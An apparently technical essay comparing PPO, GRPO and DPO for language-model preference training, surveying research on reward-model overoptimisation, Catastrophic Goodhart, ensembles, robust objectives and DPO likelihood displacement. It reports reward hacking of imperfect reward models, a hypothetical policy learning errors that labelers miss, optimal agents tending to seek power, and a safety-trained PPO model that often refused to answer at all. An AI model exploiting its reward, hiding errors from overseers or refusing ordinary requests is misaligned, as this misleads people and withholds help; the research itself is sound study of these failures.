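The move away from value models has not been steady. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used a value model in the reasoning stage of Tülu 3, where most of the attention has gone to GRPO. According to Lambert's summary, that small final stage is the only one that uses reinforcement learning, so Tülu 3 provides no evidence about which reinforcement learning algorithm is best for learning from preferences.

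*DeepSeek-V4* describes a bigger change than the choice of algorithm, because DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number for tasks without checkable answers. The policy now judges responses by reasoning about them with a written rubric, and DeepSeek trains this judging ability with reinforcement learning too. The company says this needs only a small amount of human annotation. It uses GRPO to train separate specialist models, then combines them through on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. This distillation replaced DeepSeek's earlier mixed reinforcement learning stage.

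Less is publicly known about the methods of other large developers. Lambert says that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed DeepSeek-R1's sequence of stages, but that doesn't identify the algorithm Alibaba used for preferences. The survey of recipes in Lambert's textbook mentions five rounds of RLHF for Meta's Llama 2, which is now an old model, but includes no recipe from Google or Anthropic, and none from OpenAI since InstructGPT. Lambert adds that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. These companies may have disclosed their algorithms elsewhere, but any claim that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has dropped or kept PPO needs a source from the company itself.

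DeepSeek's record shows that GRPO works at very large scale. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token, and the company says it kept GRPO's settings close to those in its earlier work. This counts in GRPO's favour, since one thing people want from a default is settings that carry over from one generation of models to the next.

DeepSeek's use of GRPO doesn't show that GRPO produces better models than PPO would. A value model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need another 3.2 terabytes to store its weights at 16 bits each, and training it would take several times more memory. A smaller value model would need less, but a developer could still sensibly choose GRPO to save memory even if PPO were slightly better. DeepSeek also invented GRPO and has years of code and experience built around it. Because DeepSeek no longer trains against a conventional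 reward model, its current practice is weak evidence about which algorithm is best for standard RLHF.

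## The case that the reward model, and not PPO, sets the limit

Some critics of RLHF think that making PPO work perfectly would solve only the smaller problem. Even if every run were stable and found the best possible policy for its objective, the objective would still depend on a reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A policy trained hard enough on that model will end up exploiting its mistakes, so a better optimiser would fail in the same way, and perhaps sooner.

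This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most people in the field accept that it applies to RLHF, but they disagree about how large the effect is, how early it sets in, and how much of it a better reward or a better optimiser could remove.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation properly requires human judgements at many points in many runs, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the human judges with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they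 optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimised with PPO, using mostly default settings and usually no KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural) for 1,000 responses and about 10 for 60,000.

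Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest score from a small proxy, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results on a single question are noisy, and the best of 30,000 answers had a good gold score again, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

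### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the original policy as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and looked for formulas that fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the damage that builds up with distance. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient, and the two methods have separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers fitted the formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory, and the second is unrealistic very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

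Setting each slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL. Reinforcement learning loses it at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

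Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for reinforcement learning. The gold score then peaks at 1.8, at a KL of 20. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1, at a KL of 106. These values are invented, but in the PPO experiments $\beta$ did fall smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while the same $\alpha$ fitted every size.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

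A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the proxy any faster, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so adding one amounted to stopping the run early. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, the strong penalty in PPO-max protects quality by keeping the policy close to its starting point, without improving the quality it reaches at a given distance.

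Best-of-n overoptimises too, although it has no clipping, value model or gradient updates. DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula used for reinforcement learning to them. This is good evidence that PPO is not the root of the problem. The optimiser still affects the outcome. PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-n at low proxy scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score with the same reward models.

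### Why the gold score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would make optimisation less efficient, but it would not make the policy worse. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the true score by the fraction

$$\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

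of the rise in the proxy. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so this kind of error can't explain a decline.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may score length itself highly, even after extra length stops helping. This fits the finding that larger reward models have a lower $\beta$, since they probably generalise better.

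Other teams have reproduced the rise and fall with different models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for example, ran standard PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In all these experiments, the gold model is itself a learned reward model, so they measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, not how far those labels depart from what people need. Gold and proxy models of the same family may also share mistakes. For both reasons, overoptimisation measured against people's actual needs could be worse than the curves imply.

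### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that $X$ exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, which leaves a small but non-negligible chance of enormous errors.

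Suppose the reference model's chance of producing a response with a reward above $t$ is $t^{-2}$. It will then exceed a million once in a trillion responses. Now change the policy so that it produces such responses with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The mean reward rises by at least $0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000$. The KL divergence is

$$0.001 \log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02.$$

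With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for gaining 1,000 points is about a thousandth of a point. A higher threshold makes the penalty even smaller. Putting a probability of one in a million on responses that score above a billion gives the same gain with a KL below 0.00003.

If those huge scores are errors, true utility has hardly changed, because 99.9% of the responses are the same as before. The policy's reward can rise without limit this way while the policy remains no more useful than the reference model, and no positive KL coefficient prevents it. If the chance of a score exceeding $t$ were $e^{-t}$, moving the same 0.001 of probability above a million would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats.

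Kwa and colleagues also proved that if $V$ and $X$ are independent, both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected utility without limit. This is because the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the KL coefficient. This factor equals $e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$, and when utility and error are independent, the second part doesn't affect the distribution of utility. If both are normally distributed and utility has a variance of 1, average utility rises by $1/\beta$, however large the errors are.

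That result relies heavily on the errors being independent of quality. Without independence, even an unbiased reward model can be unsafe. Suppose the errors average zero at every level of quality, but large errors occur only among middling responses. Selecting for extremely high scores will then return middling responses, because only their errors are large enough to produce such scores.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random tokens, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores.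 Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03, far too little to justify the roughly 13 nats of KL divergence it would have added.

Current reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. But if light tails were enough, the gold score in the OpenAI experiments should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are not independent, so features that earn a response an undeserved score also tend to make it worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

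The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that PPO would find them. PPO learns only from responses it has sampled, and a one-in-a-trillion response will almost certainly never appear in a batch. A weak optimiser therefore gives some protection against this failure, but a stronger one would remove that protection. Limiting the reward, as PPO-max does by clipping extreme scores, is a more dependable safeguard. However, clipping can also hide real differences between extreme outcomes. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

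### How much reward PPO leaves behind

PPO is not a perfect optimiser, and a recent result makes it possible to measure how far it falls short. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution, which says that $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta$ minus a constant for each prompt. Averaging this under the ideal policy, averaging it again under the reference model and subtracting gives

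$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\big[\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

This is the reward the ideal policy gains. The team showed how to estimate this reward and the corresponding KL from the reference model's samples before any training. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

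A better algorithm could get noticeably more reward than PPO does at any given distance from the reference model, which counts against the claim that the reward model sets the only limit.

It is less clear whether people would like the resulting model more, because the extra reward comes from the same imperfect score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed that the gap between training on a proxy and training on the true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with $1/\beta$. A better optimiser therefore helps when the penalty is strong, because errors stay small, but hurts when it is weak.

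KL may also be the wrong measure for comparing algorithms. In the OpenAI experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n but still reached a higher peak gold reward.

### Repairing the reward

If the reward model's mistakes are the problem, one remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

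Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The mean ranks the first response higher, 3 to 2.5, because of a single outlier. The lowest score ranks the second higher, 2.5 to 2. The variance penalty also ranks the second higher, 2.5 to 1, because it subtracts half of the first response's variance of 4 from its mean of 3.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25% of its labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the two cautious ways of combining scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

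An ensemble can't help when all its members make the same mistake, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this often happens. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 1.2 percentage points or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on summaries and dialogue. Training a policy with PPO made the disagreements larger.

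Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did. Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared some faults. Policies wrote very short summaries when trained for accuracy and long ones when trained for quality, and assistants overused stock formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later explained this mathematically. If the errors are unbiased and differ between models, averaging more models brings the policy ever closer to the one the true reward would produce, but averaging does not remove an error that all the models share.

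Ensembles also take more memory and compute. *Scalable Ensembling* reduces both by using one reward model with three output layers, which reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead estimates the uncertainty of a single reward model and penalises that uncertainty.

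**Fresh comparisons** address the cause more directly. If people label the current policy's responses and the team retrains the reward model on them, the new responses are no longer unfamiliar to it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

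In the earlier example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, four stages would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.8 to 4.3. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that distances add up. Those assumptions imply that the highest attainable score grows in proportion to the number of stages, which can't continue forever.

Fresh labels also carry a risk. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a policy soon stops producing responses the reward model underrates, so people never see them and their comparisons can't correct the mistake.

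**Constrained and robust objectives** change what the policy maximises. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) introduces a constrained method, BSPO, which discourages the policy from moving to responses outside the familiar range. Robust methods assume that the true scores lie within a set distance of the proxy's. Standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) picks the policy with the best average reward under the worst scores in that range. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. Their method, DRRO, minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same scores. They use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart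 possible rewards are.

For example, suppose the proxy scores two responses 3 and 1, and the errors in the two scores could total up to 3 points. Under DRO, the worst case is always a 3-point loss on whichever response the policy favours, so the safest choice is to write each one half the time. Under DRRO, the second response matters only to the extent that it might be the better one. The policy writes the first response five-sixths of the time and the second one-sixth, so it still uses the proxy's ranking.

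Wang and colleagues compared these repairs by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on dialogue prompts, using five seeds and no KL penalty. A separate, larger reward model served as the gold judge. The scores measure improvement over the starting model.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
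| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

In this experiment, at least, changing the reward mattered more than changing the algorithm. DRRO is GRPO with a changed reward, so its 0.16 lead over GRPO comes from that change. Switching from PPO to GRPO gained only 0.07.

The advantage may be smaller in practice. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model both to set DRRO's allowance for error, by comparing the proxy with it, and to tune other settings. An ordinary team would have to pay for human labels to get the same information. The policy was also tiny by current standards.

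Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, even though Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles always matched or beat a single reward model. The two teams measured different things, which may explain much of the discrepancy. Coste and colleagues compared gold scores at the end of training, when the policy trained with a single reward model was already past its peak. Wang and colleagues compared the peaks. An ensemble that prevents the later decline without raising the peak would do well in the first comparison but show no benefit in the second. If so, ensembles would be most valuable to a team that can't tell when to stop training.

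### Which problems a better optimiser could touch

Casper and colleagues surveyed 23 problems with RLHF. They classed ten as fundamental, meaning that researchers could overcome them only with a method that is no longer RLHF, and the rest as tractable, meaning that researchers could solve them with a better version of RLHF.

| Stage | Fundamental problems | What a better optimiser could do |
|---|---|---|
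| Human feedback | People judge hard tasks poorly; people can be misled; good feedback costs more; richer feedback takes more effort | Nothing |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward; one reward can't represent a diverse society; reward models can generalise wrongly from correct labels; optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Limit the last, by moving less far |
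| Policy | The policy may behave badly in new situations even if every reward was correct; optimal agents tend to seek power | Unclear for the first; possibly worsen the second |

The right-hand column follows from where each problem arises, but it is not part of the survey. Seven of the ten problems are present before the first PPO update. Among the 13 tractable problems, an optimiser could clearly help with unstable training, loss of variety in the policy's responses, and overfitting to the reward model between rounds of labelling. The rest mostly concern who the labellers are, what they see and how carefully they work.

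An example from the survey shows that exact optimisation can make a model's answers worse. Labelers always give answers of type A a value of 1. They give 40% of type B answers a value of 10, but overlook that value in the other 60% and give those 0. Type B has the higher average value, 4 against 1, yet type A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is therefore higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reference model writes both types equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, the optimal policy writes A about 3,300 times as often as B, which nearly eliminates the better type of answer.

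Casper and colleagues call their division between tractable and fundamental problems soft and describe several entries as marginal. They count reward hacking as fundamental because it is always possible when a reward model is imperfect, but that does not establish how much damage it does at a given distance from the initial policy. Some of the problems are also not specific to RLHF. Their appendix describes the difficulty of representing a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment in general. GRPO and RLOO have nearly all the same problems when they train on the same reward model, so these problems are a reason not to rely on RLHF alone, but not a reason to prefer another optimiser to PPO.

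### Stopping in time

Defenders of PPO can accept the overoptimisation curves and still argue that the problem is manageable, because the gold score rises before it falls. A team that stops near the peak keeps most of the gain, and can then collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and improve the score again. If so, the reward model only has to be good enough over a limited range of optimisation.

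Recent work makes the idea of a safe distance more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed an idealised case in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

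where $p$ is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model can't raise this ceiling, and the extra distance only adds risk. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, a formula with $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Both formulas imply diminishing returns from extra data. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%.

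Teams can't apply this rule directly to PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of the reference model's samples, and left policy training for future work. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, the formula gives a KL budget of about 13 nats, but PPO did not peak until 27 nats in Wang and colleagues' experiment. PPO uses KL less efficiently, so each team would have to find its own stopping point.

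Finding that point is hard because real RLHF has no gold curve to watch. Casper and colleagues note that overoptimisation is difficult to detect without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring. The reward itself is no guide, since the two broken runs in the reproduction by Huang and colleagues earned the highest penalised rewards. KL divergence and disagreement among several reward models are more useful warnings, but a team still needs some human judgements to learn what level of either is too high. The team should also stop training at a measured distance from the starting model rather than after a fixed number of steps, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with identical settings could end up at quite different distances. PPO's stability does matter for quality here, because an unstable run can jump past the peak between two checks.

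New comparisons keep the reward model consistent with the labelers' judgement, so it can only be as good as that judgement. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If a policy learned to make errors that labelers miss, its ratings would keep improving with every new round of labels, and neither early stopping nor retraining would reveal the problem.

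## Whether PPO gives better-aligned models than direct preference optimisation

One way to avoid the problems with a separate reward model is to train without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. DPO is much simpler than PPO and needs much less compute, so PPO should be the default only if it produces clearly better models.

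### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the exact solution to PPO's objective, written here with the constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

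Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting this reward into the reward model's training loss, with the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

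DPO training uses only the policy and the reference model. It doesn't need PPO's separate reward model and value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate any text. DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and on the labelers' judgement.

A falling DPO loss doesn't guarantee a rising expected reward, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Suppose the scaling factor $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The gap between the two changes is 10, which $\beta$ scales to 1, and the loss is 0.31. If the two log-probabilities had instead fallen by 20 and 30, the loss would be the same, even though the preferred response would be about 485 million times less likely than before.

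### A response that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues argue that this freedom makes DPO riskier than PPO. They prove that any policy PPO could reach by perfectly optimising a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss. They then show that DPO has other solutions, which PPO cannot reach, using an example with three possible responses and a single comparison in the data, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$.

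| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the preferred response $y_1$ probability $a$ and the rejected response $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is lowest whenever $b$ is 0, so DPO can put 90% of the probability on $y_3$, a response nobody has judged. PPO can't, because the reference model would never write $y_3$, which makes the KL penalty for giving it any probability infinite.

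The example depends heavily on a response having a probability of zero under the reference model. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no response has a probability of exactly zero. DPO's derivation also divides by the reference probability, so it doesn't cover such a response.

Suppose the reference probabilities were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead. The DPO policy in the table would then be the ideal policy for a reward model that scores $y_3$ above $y_1$ by

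$$\beta\left[\log\frac{0.9}{0.02} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.49}\right] \approx 5.4\,\beta,$$

or 0.54 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. The data say nothing about $y_3$, so a reward model with this error fits them as well as any other, and a perfect run of PPO would produce the same bad policy. The same argument works for any reference model that gives every response some probability, so the strict difference between the two methods disappears. A low starting probability also gives less protection than one might expect. If $y_3$ had a reference probability of one in a million, a scoring error of about 1.5 points would be enough.

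In practice, the two methods still treat $y_3$ differently. If PPO's policy starts to write $y_3$, the reward model scores it, and may well score it correctly if it has learned what good answers have in common. DPO never scores $y_3$, whose probability changes only as a side effect of training on the other two responses. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. The reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from favouring them. DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. This is only a toy experiment, but unlike the proof, it doesn't depend on a reference probability of zero.

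### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Experiments on real language models give stronger evidence of the problem. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that this happens on test data as well as on the training pairs.

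Displacement can be harmless if the probability shifts to responses with the same meaning. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the tokens that gained most.

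This happens because a language model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with an internal vector for the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, for illustration, that "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0), where the first number stands for negation and the second for emphasis. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (−1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +2. The training raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

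The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and marked refusals as better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representation raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an imitation term to the loss also raised it, but by less.

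A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) links the effect to overconfidence. A DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it if the response wins less often. Researchers are still looking for a general solution. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) proposes changing the penalty from which DPO is derived.

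### Safety and helpfulness on the same data

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. When both responses were safe, they counted the more helpful one as better. Otherwise, they counted the safer one as better. They also tried iterated DPO, in which the latest policy writes new responses, a learned reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Models that took no part in training judged helpfulness and safety, with helpfulness measured relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset. These are their main results for Llama 2 7B.

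| Method | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −2.12 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

PPO appears slightly safer than DPO and much more helpful. But the DPO model in this table was trained on data filtered to include only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO used all the pairs. An appendix gives results for both methods with each filter.

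| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

On the full dataset, PPO leads in safety by 28 points, not 4. PPO was at a disadvantage in this comparison because DPO started from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe responses. When PPO started from the same model, it reached +4.47 and 99.6%.

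With both filters, though, DPO did better than PPO on both measures. Every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe response, so the reward model learned only about safety. PPO optimised this poor reward very effectively. Refusing is always safe, and Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often refused to answer at all.

The filters' benefit to DPO's safety fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals were the most likely to cause displacement, since the filters remove pairs like these. A team can therefore avoid much of DPO's safety problem by choosing its data carefully, but on SafeRLHF this made the model less helpful.

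### Head-to-head comparisons

PPO's lead was smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH-RLHF), where Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and human judges compare the models' responses.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO wins | Ties | PPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO against iterated DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
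| PPO against iterated DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts. If PPO and DPO were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. The judges agreed on which method was better, which makes a real advantage more likely, but the advantage over iterated DPO could easily be zero.

Researchers at Ai2 ran a broader comparison in 2024, using 13-billion-parameter models and a range of preference datasets. PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average across their benchmarks. It was 2.3 points better on safety and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Better preference data raised scores by up to 8 points, so a team with ordinary data and a limited budget would probably gain more by improving the data than by switching to PPO. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by a member of the team, describes the difficulty of getting more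 out of PPO. Switching to PPO on the same data added 1.2 points, but then using a 70-billion-parameter reward model improved results on only some benchmarks.

### Why the largest benchmark disagrees

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) at Google tested seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Their top performers were IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning, but not PPO. IPO is a close relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one. Best-of-n cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred each trained model to the SFT model.

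| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Actor-critic | 56% | 59% |

On dialogue, PPO did slightly better than two of the methods named as top performers, and IPO barely improved on the SFT model. But PPO trailed DPO by 10 or 11 points on both tasks, which is about two standard errors with 200 prompts per method.

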